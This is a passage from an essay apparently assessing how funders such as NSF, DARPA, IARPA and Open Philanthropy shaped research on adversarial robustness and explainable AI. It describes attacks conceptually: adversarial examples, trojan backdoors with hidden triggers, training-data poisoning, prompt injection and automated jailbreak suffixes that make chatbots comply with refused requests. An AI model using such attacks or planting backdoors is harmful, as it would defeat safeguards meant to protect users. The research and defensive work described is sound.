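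*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that distillation's protection was mostly an accidental effect of rounding. Distillation made the network's internal scores roughly 100 times larger, which pushed the final probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounded the gradient to zero. Earlier attacks failed because they relied on that gradient to find how to change an image. Carlini and Wagner worked with the internal scores instead, and their three attacks succeeded on every image they tried. They published the code and urged anyone proposing a defence to test it against these attacks first.

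The paper's acknowledgement names Intel, Qualcomm, Cisco, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Hewlett Foundation. Judging by its number, the Air Force award dates from fiscal year 2012, before the discovery that the paper is about. The Air Force was funding computer security in general, and two security researchers used some of that money to study a new problem. Both had already worked on attacking machine learning, using voice commands that a phone obeys but a person can't understand.

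NSF's part in the next important paper is similar. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned adversarial training into a precise mathematical problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, δ a change that the attacker may make, θ the network's adjustable numbers and *L* its error. The attacker picks the allowed change that most increases the error on each image, and training adjusts θ to make the resulting error as small as possible. Finding the worst change exactly is too hard, so the MIT team approximated it with many small steps, bringing the image back within the allowed limit after each. They restarted this search up to 100,000 times from random points and reached about the same error each time, which suggested that no attack of this general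 type would do much better.

Their MNIST network classified over 89 per cent of images correctly under the strongest attack they ran. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, classified 46 per cent correctly under the strongest attack and 87 per cent when the images were unaltered. The method comes with no proof of robustness, but the team invited outsiders to attack both networks, and the method became the usual starting point for later defences.

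"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) had five authors. Four had support from an NSF award whose number begins with 15, and one of those four also had support from an NSF award beginning with 11. These digits normally give the year of the proposal, so the older award can't have been for work on adversarial examples in neural networks, which Szegedy and colleagues described in 2013. The newer one might have been, but Mądry was then known for work on optimisation and graph algorithms. Mądry also had fellowships from Google and the Sloan Foundation, and the fifth author had a Google fellowship.

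NSF does better here on the four tests than most funders that meant to support robustness. The money was early, the lead researcher was new to the topic, and his group stayed with it, publishing on image rotations and on the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. But Google and Sloan were also paying, so it is hard to say that the work needed NSF's money, and the research direction was already more than three years old. NSF's award seems to have let an established theorist follow his interests into robustness, much as the Howard Hughes appointments let biologists follow theirs.

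### Two proofs in the same autumn

By 2017 many published defences had failed in the same way as distillation. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) described an arms race that attackers were winning, and noted that several defences accepted at a recent conference had been broken before the review period ended. Wong and Kolter wanted a guarantee against every attack of a given size, including attacks not yet invented.

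Wong and Kolter considered all the outputs an attacker could produce by changing an image within a set limit. Because this set has a complicated shape, they enclosed it in a larger, simpler shape and checked whether every point in the larger shape led to the correct label. If so, no attack within the limit could succeed. If not, the image might still be safe, but they couldn't prove it. They then trained the network to make the proof succeed as often as possible. On MNIST, with changes of up to a tenth of the full brightness range, they proved that no attack could cause more than 5.8 per cent errors. The best attack they ran caused 4.1 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for an ordinary network. Training took 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as usual.

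Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, at Stanford, had posted a different solution slightly earlier. They bounded the worst case with a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve reliably, and trained the network to lower that bound. Their guarantee was weaker, with an error rate of up to 35 per cent for the same size of attack, and it covered only networks with two layers. Wong and Kolter's method guaranteed an error rate of at most 26 per cent on a network of the same design. Neither method could be used to prove much about a network trained with the other.

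The publication dates put the two papers in the wrong order. The surviving version of the Stanford paper, by Raghunathan and colleagues, is from January 2018, and the first version of Wong and Kolter's paper is from November 2017. But Raghunathan and colleagues state that Wong and Kolter's paper appeared shortly after an initial version of their own. Applying the timing test to these dates alone would wrongly suggest that the Stanford group's funders came second.

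Wong and Kolter, at Carnegie Mellon, acknowledged one source of funding, a DARPA Young Faculty Award, which goes to academics early in their careers. The award number contains a 17, so DARPA probably made the award within about a year before the paper. The Stanford group's next paper, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), names the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, along with fellowships for Steinhardt from NSF and the Hertz Foundation. Its method improved considerably on the group's first result and could check networks trained without it in mind, including a four-layer network trained by Mądry's approach. For that network, it proved that no attack would raise the error rate above 18 per cent, while the version of Wong and Kolter's bound used for comparison could prove nothing. The method took about 25 minutes of computing per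 image.

Within weeks of each other, two groups working independently and with different sponsors published the first practical ways to train a network and prove its robustness. This is about the best evidence in the funding record of what would have happened without a grant. The next team was a few weeks behind, so *H* in the earlier formula was close to zero. Neither DARPA nor the foundations can have brought certified training forward by much, because either group would have produced it without the other. It is easier to defend the claim that funding brought forward the semidefinite method in particular, since nobody else seems to have been about to publish it.

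The two groups also helped each other. Wong and Kolter trained a network for the Stanford group's comparison, and Wong supplied more experimental results for the 2018 paper. Some of the Stanford research that the foundations funded therefore depended on work that DARPA had funded at Carnegie Mellon.

Unlike either of these methods, randomized smoothing could handle large photographs. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Kolter gave it its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The classifier looks at many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn an answer that leads by a wide margin. The wider the margin, the larger the change that the proof covers. Researchers at Columbia University had already proved a weaker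 guarantee for the same idea. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) later applied it to attackers who change the labels in the training data. By 2019 several groups and sponsors were active in certified robustness, so whoever paid for smoothing added to an existing line of research, although the result was probably the most useful of the three methods.

| Paper | Where the authors worked | Funders acknowledged |
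|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | Google, New York University, Montreal, Facebook | None |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | Google | None |
| Carlini and Wagner, 2016 | Berkeley | Intel, Qualcomm, Cisco, Air Force, Hewlett Foundation |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | MIT | NSF, Google, Sloan Foundation |
| Wong and Kolter, 2017 | Carnegie Mellon | DARPA |
| *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, 2018 | Stanford | Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy, Hertz Foundation, NSF |

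All four university papers in the table list government funding, and three also list foundation funding. Only one lists a foundation concerned with AI safety.

### Foundation money before 2021

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held one of the first open grant competitions in AI safety. It awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. Most of the money came from Elon Musk, and Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million. Percy Liang, at Stanford, received roughly $255,000 for a project on detecting failures and making systems robust to them.

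Of the early foundation grants, this one is the most likely to have changed what a researcher worked on. Liang was known mainly for research on language, and the award came about two years before his group's first papers on adversarial examples, which included attacks on reading-comprehension systems as well as the certified defences. The group kept publishing on robustness afterwards. The grant did not start the field, since Goodfellow and colleagues had already published and the Army and Air Force were already paying other groups. Steinhardt might also have worked on certified defences without it, because his fellowships from NSF and the Hertz Foundation left him free to choose his topic. The institute's money probably helped a strong group enter a young field early.

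In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave Stanford about $1.3 million over four years for Liang and several graduate students to work on AI safety. This is presumably the award that the 2018 paper acknowledges. It probably did not prompt the group's first certified defence, which was posted only months after the award started, when Liang already had the institute's grant. The timing fits the later semidefinite paper better. The four-year commitment may also have let students plan a whole doctorate around the subject, a benefit that no single paper would show. On the record up to 2018, though, Open Philanthropy backed a group that had already turned to robustness with money from the 2015 competition, which Open Philanthropy had partly funded.

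The Hewlett Foundation funded the field indirectly. In 2014 it gave $45 million for research on cybersecurity policy, divided equally among Berkeley, MIT and Stanford. Berkeley used its share to set up the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, which later became one of five sponsors of Carlini and Wagner, who were already working on adversarial attacks. Hewlett did not choose adversarial examples as a topic. Its money probably added to the project's budget, or replaced some of what Intel or the Air Force would have paid. How much each sponsor contributed is unknown, so Hewlett's role could have been larger.

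The smallest payment on record was $2,351, which Open Philanthropy gave Daniel Kang, Jacob Steinhardt, Yi Sun and Alex Zhai to reimburse technology costs for studying robustness to unforeseen adversaries, meaning attacks of a kind the defender did not train against. Most defences of the time assumed a limit on how much each pixel could change. An attacker who rotates a picture or wears specially printed glasses is not bound by that limit.

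Other researchers had already pointed out this gap. Wong and Kolter gave both of those examples in 2017 and listed attacks beyond simple limits as one of two main problems left to solve. Mądry and colleagues had tested their networks against a second type of attack as well as the one used in training. Steinhardt had worked on robustness for some time, and a reimbursement covers costs that people were willing to take on. The payment therefore probably had a modest effect, perhaps a faster or larger set of experiments. Open Philanthropy itself claimed only that it expected to accelerate progress. Even a small gain could have been worth the price. If the payment brought the result forward by one week, a year's progress at the same rate would have cost about $122,000.

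Payments like this one can be missing from grant databases. It was a contractor agreement, and Open Philanthropy typically doesn't publish pages for those. Researchers may have received other small payments for computing time that a search of published grants would not find. Open Philanthropy's larger grants to robustness laboratories, from 2021 onwards, are much better documented.

### GARD and TrojAI

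The government money described so far came through general awards. In 2019, DARPA and IARPA each began a programme specifically about attacks on machine learning, more than five years after the first paper on adversarial examples in neural networks.

DARPA announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme in February of that year. The agency wanted a theory of what makes a system vulnerable, defences that work against many kinds of attack at once, and a shared way of testing them in realistic settings. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one team, and in April 2020 they described their part as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. Other participants included the University of Maryland, IBM, the nonprofit research organisation MITRE and the contractor Two Six Technologies.

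The clearest additions came from the testing work, including tools that DARPA made public in December 2021. Armory, a test bed from Two Six, runs a defence against a range of attacks under fixed conditions, so different teams' results can be compared. APRICOT, from MITRE, is a collection of over 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in real scenes. These tools addressed a serious weakness in earlier research, in which defenders often chose which attacks to test against and then reported success.

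Companies and universities had started building shared tools before the GARD programme existed, however. Cleverhans dates from 2016, the year Carlini and Wagner released their attacks as a benchmark, and Mądry's group issued its public challenge in 2017. IBM released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which later became part of the GARD collection, in 2018. DARPA paid to extend and maintain it. Researchers get little credit for maintaining software, so without DARPA's funding this work might well have happened more slowly or not at all.

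GARD's teams also had a track record. Tom Goldstein's group at Maryland, for example, had published a way of hiding poisoned images in training data in 2018. Other sponsors had been active for years. Judged by timing, track record and other funders, GARD added to an existing line of research. Testing whether it led researchers to change topics would require tracking the team members' work before and after 2019. This would be most informative for companies such as Intel and Two Six, which may have assigned staff to the subject because there was a contract for it.

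IARPA's TrojAI has a stronger claim to novelty. It deals with trojans, or backdoors, which an attacker plants during training. The network behaves normally until its input contains a hidden trigger. In a well-known 2017 example, researchers at New York University trained a network that read stop signs correctly but reported a speed limit when the sign had a small sticker on it. An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the backdoor, because the test images don't contain the sticker.

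The programme's organisers asked for software that could inspect a finished network and estimate the probability that it contained a trojan, without any description of the trigger. To test the software, they trained large batches of networks, put trojans in about half of them and kept secret which ones. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University wrote software for generating the networks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, ran the tests and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Later rounds moved from image classifiers to other kinds of model, including ones that process text.

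Some detection methods predate IARPA's TrojAI program, so IARPA didn't pay for the first work on the question. Mądry and two colleagues showed in 2018 how to pick out poisoned examples from a training set, and by the spring of 2019 another group could find certain triggers using only the trained network and a few clean images. IARPA added a supply of test cases that would have been tedious and expensive for a university group to make. Training a thousand networks and hiding something in half of them doesn't produce a paper with a striking result, and a company would have had little reason to do it for its competitors. TrojAI was probably the first to take on this narrower task, and early enough to affect how the field developed.

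The leaderboard also accepted entries from groups without a contract with IARPA. These groups used the programme's networks and scores for free, and a search of acknowledgements for IARPA's name could easily miss them.

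## What did Open Philanthropy's grants to robustness labs add?

In 2021 Open Philanthropy began making grants to university laboratories for research on adversarial robustness. By then the standard attacks on image classifiers, and the standard ways of training classifiers to resist them, were two to seven years old, and DARPA and IARPA already had teams under contract.

The table lists twelve of these grants. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures published most of the amounts on their grant pages. The amount for Shibani Santurkar's grant comes from Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026), a database entry checked against the foundation's own list. "Early career" is the foundation's label, except for Aditi Raghunathan, who was a postdoctoral researcher when she got her first grant, and Chaowei Xiao, who had recently become a professor.

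| Researcher | University | Date | Amount | Term | Career stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | 2021 | $1,430,000 | 3 years | Established |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | 2021 | $330,000 | 3 years | Established |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | 2021 | $330,000 | 3 years | Established |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | January 2021 | $265,000 | 3 years | Early |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | August 2021 | $330,792 | 3 years | Early |
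| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | August 2021 | $330,792 | 3 years | Early |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | August 2021 | $320,000 | 3 years | Early |
| Aditi Raghunathan | UC Berkeley | August 2021 | $87,829 | Not stated | Early |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | 2021 | $730,000 | 3 years | Early |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Carnegie Mellon | After August 2021 | $343,235 | 3 years | Early |
| Chaowei Xiao | Arizona State | August 2022 | $200,000 | 3 years | Early |
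| Xiangyu Zhang | Purdue | Before July 2023 | $170,000 | Not stated | Established |
| **Total** | | | **$4,867,648** | | |

Early-career researchers received $2.61 million of this and established professors $2.26 million, most of which went to Mądry. The list isn't complete, since Open Philanthropy also gave Berkeley $330,000 for Dawn Song's research. At the University of Tübingen in Germany, it supported Matthias Hein with $300,000, Matthias Bethge with $575,000 and Wieland Brendel, whom it classed as early-career, with $590,000. With these four grants and a second one to Xie, the total is about $6.8 million for 15 researchers, split almost evenly between the two career stages. That is about 4 per cent of what the foundation committed to AI safety in 2024 alone.

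Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)* describes Xie's second grant as $114,000 for the salaries and other costs of two graduate students. If that covered one year, each student cost $57,000 a year. At that rate, Kolter's $330,000 would have paid for two students for nearly the whole three-year term, and Mądry's grant would have paid for about eight students for the same length of time.

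### What the recipients had already published

All 15 had worked on attacks or defences before their grants. Mądry, Wagner and Kolter had led some of the field's best-known research. Wagner had co-developed the attacks that broke defensive distillation and co-written a paper on defeating most of the defences it examined from a single conference. That paper won a best paper award in 2018, according to Dark Reading's *David Wagner*.

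Most of the early-career recipients came from groups that were already prominent in the field. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) cites a paper from the same year on why robust classifiers need more training data. Open Philanthropy later gave four of the cited paper's five authors, Schmidt, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, a combined $2.8 million, well over half the total in the table.

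Jia and Raghunathan came from Percy Liang's group at Stanford, which Open Philanthropy had supported since 2017. That year, Jia and Liang showed that adding a distracting sentence to a passage could make reading-comprehension systems give wrong answers. Raghunathan was lead author on the group's certified defences work. So five of the seven early-career researchers in the table came from two existing networks of collaborators.

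Xie had published a defence that randomly resizes images before classifying them. Xiao and Song had made adversarial examples by slightly bending images instead of changing their colours. Hein had proved an early robustness guarantee in 2017 and later helped create AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing defences. Brendel had worked in Bethge's group, which had built another widely used collection of attacks.

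Zhang comes closest to being a newcomer. He was mainly a software researcher, and his group's work on neural networks had concentrated on finding backdoors, partly with money from IARPA's TrojAI programme. Open Philanthropy paid him to make language models more robust to adversarial attacks, which was a new emphasis within a field he already worked in.

Judging by timing and track record, the grants added to an existing research direction, at least for the researchers named on the grant pages.

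Catherine Olsson, who had published on adversarial examples with Nicholas Carlini and Ian Goodfellow in 2018, had a large part in choosing the recipients. She investigated at least eight of the grants, alone or with a colleague, and those eight came to almost $4 million. Open Philanthropy's rules would have let her back people whom nobody else had noticed, but an NSF panel of robustness researchers would probably have ranked her choices highly too. Choosing such people was a sensible way to get good research, but it makes it more likely that they could have found money elsewhere.

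### Three recipients before and after

David Wagner, a senior researcher at UC Berkeley, hardly changed his research topic for more than two years after the grant. His publications from before and after it allow a fairly direct comparison. In 2020, the year before the grant, his group published a defence against adversarial patches, which are printed stickers that make a classifier misread a scene. In 2023 the group published a large benchmark of realistic patches and a paper on making classifiers more robust by having them recognise the parts of an object. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists both. The software the group has released for its projects also deals mostly with attacks on classifiers.

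In December 2023, Wagner and colleagues released Jatmo, a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model has to read. *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques* (2024) cites Jatmo among the early work on the problem. Jatmo came out just within the grant's three-year term, but also a year after the release of ChatGPT, when security researchers everywhere were looking at language models. That wider interest is a simpler explanation than the grant for the group's move to language models.

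Brendel's work shows even more continuity. In 2019 he contributed to *On evaluating adversarial robustness*, a guide to testing defences properly, and to *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, which introduced a new class of attacks for such tests. He was still working on the same problem after the grant. For *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), he and his co-authors altered 13 published defences so that any correct attack had to succeed against them, then ran the attacks that the defences' inventors had originally used. The original attack failed in 11 cases. This result is valuable because it means that the evidence for those 11 defences was never sound. But Brendel also led a group under the German Research Foundation's Emmy Noether programme for early-career scientists, so he had at least one other source of money for robustness research.

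Santurkar's publications changed the most, moving away from the subject of her grant. In 2020 she, Tsipras and Mądry built a test of whether a classifier that has learned some breeds of an animal can recognise others, which is a form of robustness to unusual inputs that involves no attacker. After moving to Stanford she studied whether captions help image models learn, and in 2023 she led *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, which compared language models' answers with Americans' answers in opinion polls. Tsipras, who moved to Stanford at the same time on an identical grant, also turned to language models.

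Open Philanthropy had offered both Santurkar and Tsipras support for work on adversarial robustness, but their move to language models should not count as a failure of the grants. Flexible money for a young researcher can pay for a better idea than the one in the proposal, as it did when Mario Capecchi spent his NIH grant on a project his reviewers had disliked. Still, the grants probably had little influence on the direction Santurkar and Tsipras took, because they had joined a department where many people were moving to language models at once.

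None of these comparisons has a control group, and publication lists such as dblp's don't show who funded each paper. The three-year window can also mislead, because laboratories spend grants over time. Good Ventures' *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research* has an unusually clear example. Xiao's $200,000 grant dates from August 2022. By March 2024 he had moved to the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and $180,707 moved with him. More than halfway through the three-year term, he had spent less than 10 per cent of the money. The grant can have contributed very little to the papers he published in that time, but a simple comparison of dates would credit the foundation with all of them.

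### From image classifiers to language models

If the grants changed the course of research, they most likely did so in the shift from attacks on image classifiers to attacks on chatbots. Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker who bypasses this training can cause more damage than one who makes a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Several of Open Philanthropy's grantees were well placed to study the problem when it became urgent.

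In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Zou, Wang and colleagues, reported an automatic way to find text that, when added to a request a chatbot would normally refuse, made it comply. Text found using freely available models also worked on some commercial chatbots. People had already written such jailbreaks by hand, but earlier attempts to automate them had mostly failed against models trained to refuse. Three of the researchers founded a security company, Gray Swan. On its website, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, also by Zou, Wang and colleagues, credits the result with setting off a "gold rush" of research on jailbreaks and defences. The researchers have an interest in saying so, although the paper did become a common starting point for later work.

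Kolter was one of the authors, and the three-year grant that Open Philanthropy gave Carnegie Mellon for his research in 2021 covered the date of publication. It would be easy to conclude that the foundation paid for the breakthrough, but the paper's acknowledgements don't mention it. They name four other sources:

- the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, for computing
- DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, under one agreement
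- the US Army Research Office
- NSF

Judging by their award numbers, the three government awards date from 2015, 2021 and 2019, all before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they can't have been a response to jailbroken chatbots. As with Carlini and Wagner's Air Force award, general government support was already in place when a new question came up.

Open Philanthropy may have helped pay for the computers indirectly, through the general support it gave the Center for AI Safety in 2022. Kolter's grant may also have covered part of his time, and he may not have thought to mention it, since federal awards usually require an acknowledgement and foundation gifts often don't. But the acknowledgements list four sources in some detail, so Kolter most likely used the foundation's money for other projects.

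Chance also played a part. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* explains that the team began with an open chatbot from Meta. Zifan Wang then decided to try the attack on ChatGPT, and to the team's surprise, it worked. Matt Fredrikson, another author, said they hadn't set out to attack commercial systems. He had found weaknesses in image classifiers in 2020 and helped write one of the early papers on adversarial examples, so he too had a long record in the field before any of this money arrived.

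The foundation has a stronger claim to credit for the work that Zou and colleagues built on. They adapted a 2020 method of searching for prompts and describe a March 2023 method as an improvement on the 2020 one. Raghunathan and Jacob Steinhardt helped develop the 2023 method. Open Philanthropy had paid for Raghunathan's postdoctoral research and then made its larger grant to her at Carnegie Mellon. Steinhardt had received $1.1 million over three years from the foundation in December 2019, which Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* says was partly for students to work on robustness. Both researchers were therefore applying robustness methods to language models a few months before Zou and colleagues' result, and the foundation was among their supporters.

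Many other researchers were working on closely related questions. In February 2023 Tom Goldstein's group at Maryland, which had worked on DARPA's GARD programme, published its own method of searching for prompts. That month Eric Wong, who had developed certified defences with Kolter on DARPA money, co-wrote another paper on attacking models through their prompts. In June, Carlini and colleagues, including Schmidt, reported that existing text attacks were too weak to break chatbots reliably but that altered images could break models that accept pictures. In the same month as the Carnegie Mellon paper, Steinhardt and two colleagues published an analysis of why safety training fails. The Carnegie Mellon team was probably only months ahead of the next. Zou and colleagues wrote that any dedicated team would have found their techniques eventually. They had a reason to say this, because they were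 justifying their decision to publish, but the other papers support the claim.

The foundation has a better case with a less famous project, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, published in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT. Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy supported, wanted a story-completion system that would almost never describe someone getting hurt. They trained a classifier to reject violent completions, paid contractors to find ones that slipped through, and trained it again on those. The contractors then needed about twice as long to find a new failure. The project applied the adversarial training that Goodfellow and Mądry had practised on images to text, with people doing much of the attacking.

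Redwood Research paid for the project itself, and the acknowledgements name no other funder. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, proposed it, and two senior members of Open Philanthropy's staff discussed it or commented on drafts. The project does well on the test of other funders. It was also well timed, as early work on making language models reliable in the worst case, though researchers had been attacking text classifiers for years. The foundation's clearest early contribution to robustness in language models therefore seems to have come from an organisation whose staff chose the problem for safety reasons, rather than from its grants to the university laboratories with the longest record in robustness.

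Among the grants to laboratories, only Zhang's specifically mentions language models. It came months before the Carnegie Mellon paper, so someone at the foundation saw the need before interest surged. Open Philanthropy also gave $45,000 for a project led by Stephen Casper on latent adversarial training, which trains a language model to behave well even when an attack disturbs its internal calculations instead of its input. Both grants were small, and companies soon had strong commercial reasons to fund the subject.

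### Early careers and a reason to care about safety

Open Philanthropy gave the same reason for the money on nearly all its grant pages from 2021. It supported Wagner's work on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety", and most of the other pages use the same words. The pages don't explain how robustness research would improve safety, and the connection isn't obvious. A classifier that mistakes one animal for another has made a simple error, but Open Philanthropy was worried about an AI system that remains competent in unfamiliar situations while pursuing a goal its designers never intended. It described this concern in a 2021 draft of its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*.

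Research on robustness could help with this in at least two ways. Methods for finding the inputs on which a classifier fails might also find the situations in which a more capable system misbehaves, which was the idea behind the Redwood project. The researchers might also apply their skills to safety problems. If neither happens, a more robust image classifier has many uses but does little to reduce the risk that justified the grant. The draft call listed four research directions, and adversarial robustness wasn't one of them. The call was unfinished, and it may have omitted robustness because the foundation was already funding it in other ways. Even so, robustness can't have been central to the foundation's research agenda by the end of that year.

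A critic could reasonably question why a foundation that looks for neglected causes funded this work when companies and several government agencies already did. On this view, a $330,000 grant to a professor as well established as Song or Wagner mostly replaced money that others would have provided, or paid for one more good student in a lab that already had many.

For the established professors, this criticism is hard to answer. The foundation's money did have one practical advantage, though it didn't give the research a new direction. The draft call limited a university's overhead charge to 10 per cent of direct costs. If the same limit applied to the laboratory grants, $300,000 of a $330,000 grant went on research. US universities have often charged federal agencies 50 per cent or more on most direct costs, and at that rate an agency would have paid about $450,000 for the same work.

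The early-career grants are easier to defend. A new professor has no laboratory yet, and $320,000 can let her take on students in her first year instead of spending that year writing proposals. NSF also has awards for new faculty, but postdoctoral researchers can't apply for them. Tsipras, Santurkar and Raghunathan were all at that stage in August 2021, and their first grants came to about $750,000. Other funders were probably least likely to cover this part of the programme. It is harder to know what the three would have done without the grants. All had excellent records and could probably have found other university posts or gone to a company, so the grants may have affected where they worked more than whether they worked on machine learning.

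Supporters of the grants could also argue that the foundation gave an established field a different purpose. The draft call says that researchers who understand the foundation's views on AI risk would work more productively on its chosen topics. If a grant persuaded a robustness expert to take those risks seriously, it might have changed that person's choices for a decade, and the acknowledgements in their papers would not show it. Some later careers fit this account. Mądry took leave from MIT and by late 2023 was leading the OpenAI team that assesses catastrophic risks from the company's models, and Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. But OpenAI had good reason to want two of the best-known people in the field, with or without a foundation grant.

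The idea was also spreading by other routes. Zou and colleagues warned that attacks on language models would matter more as the models began to act on their own, and Fredrikson told his university's press office much the same thing. Their warning was very close to the foundation's concern, and in the paper they thanked DARPA, the Air Force, the Army and NSF. The Center for AI Safety may have had some influence on the warning. But by 2023 anyone who had watched a chatbot fail and read about plans to connect chatbots to email and bank accounts could have reached the same conclusion.

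## What did DARPA's explainable AI programme start?

DARPA was late to fund robustness research but started earlier on interpretability. It formulated its Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme in 2015, called for proposals in August 2016 and funded research teams from May 2017 until 2021. Some histories of explainable AI date the field's formation to the 2016 call, so the programme is a good test of whether a government agency can start a new research direction.

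DARPA designed the programme more for people who use AI systems than for those who build them. An intelligence analyst, for example, may use software that searches video and text for suspicious activity. The software raises many false alarms, so she has to decide which alerts to investigate further. An officer testing a drone has to decide which future missions it can handle. DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), includes a challenge problem for each situation. In the first, a system classifies events in video and other data and explains its choices to an analyst. In the second, a system learns by trial and error to control a simulated vehicle and explains its behaviour to an operator.

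Each team had to build a model that was easier to explain and an interface that presented the explanations. DARPA suggested three ways to get such a model. A team could modify a neural network so that its internal parts were easier to describe. It could use a different kind of model with a readable structure, such as a list of if-then rules. Or it could fit a simpler model to an existing system's behaviour without examining the system's internals. A separate team would work on the psychology of explanation.

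Gunning (2016), the programme's manager, expected 8 to 12 development teams, each costing $800,000 to $2 million a year, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for applicants. DARPA chose 11 teams, most of them partnerships between several institutions. It gave the psychology work to the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), and the Naval Research Laboratory acted as evaluator. According to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018), part of its budget book for Congress, the programme had $11.1 million in 2017 and $18.4 million in 2018, and the agency asked for $22.0 million for 2019. The 2019 request was more than three times the $6.8 million that Open Philanthropy gave the 15 robustness researchers described earlier.

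### Explanations before 2016

Researchers have tried to make AI systems explain themselves since the 1970s. MYCIN, a medical program at Stanford, recommended antibiotics by applying rules that experts had written. When it asked a question, a doctor could type "why" to see the rule it was using. In the 1980s, DARPA helped fund a project on explainable expert systems at the University of Southern California. These programs could list their reasoning steps, but Gunning and Aha point out in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that a summary of a system's inner workings often didn't give users the explanation they needed.

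A neural network has no written rules to list. In December 2013, the month in which Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples, Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford proposed a way round this, the saliency map. If *S* is the network's score for a label such as "pneumonia" and *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i*, the saliency of that pixel is

|∂*S* / ∂*x*ᵢ|.

This is how fast the score changes when the pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. One calculation gives the value for every pixel, and a picture of the values shows where the network is most sensitive. In the earlier X-ray example, the metal letter would stand out.

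LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin at the University of Washington posted in February 2016, works on any classifier and needs no access to its insides. To explain one prediction, LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for example by hiding random patches of a photograph, and records the classifier's answer to each. It then fits a simple formula *g* to the classifier *f* by minimising

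the sum over copies *z* of π(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]², plus a penalty for complexity.

The weight π(*z*) is larger for copies that resemble the original, so *g* only has to approximate the classifier near the original. The explanation consists of the patches with the largest weights in *g*.

To test LIME on people, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed its predictions to 27 students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

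Researchers in human-computer interaction had gone further with a simpler model. In 2015 Todd Kulesza, Margaret Burnett and colleagues built an interface that explained how a program sorted text and let users correct the program. Its users understood the program 52 per cent better than people with an ordinary interface and could fix its mistakes up to twice as efficiently.

DARPA cited both LIME and this interface as promising work to build on. Before the programme funded anyone, researchers already had methods for explaining neural networks and had found that explanations could help people. But few projects had combined a complex model, a carefully designed interface and a serious experiment with users.

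### Who paid for the algorithms

The table gives the funders that six well-known papers on explanation methods acknowledge.

| Method and main institutions | First posted | Funders acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps, Oxford | December 2013 | European Research Council, Nvidia |
| LIME, Washington | February 2016 | Office of Naval Research, TerraSwarm (partly funded by DARPA) |
| Grad-CAM, Virginia Tech and Georgia Tech | October 2016 | NSF, Navy, Army, DARPA's XAI programme, private foundations, companies |
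| Network Dissection, MIT | April 2017 | NSF, Defense Department, MIT, Toyota, Google, Amazon, Facebook, Nvidia |
| SHAP, Washington | May 2017 | NSF, NIH, American Cancer Society |
| GAN Dissection, MIT | November 2018 | DARPA's XAI programme, NSF, MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab |

The XAI programme did not fund LIME, one of the most widely used explanation methods, although *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) credits it with funding both LIME and Grad-CAM. DARPA did help fund LIME through TerraSwarm, a research centre on networks of sensors and other small devices that DARPA supported together with the semiconductor industry. The LIME paper also acknowledges Navy awards, whose numbers date from fiscal year 2013. DARPA later cited LIME when it announced the XAI programme.

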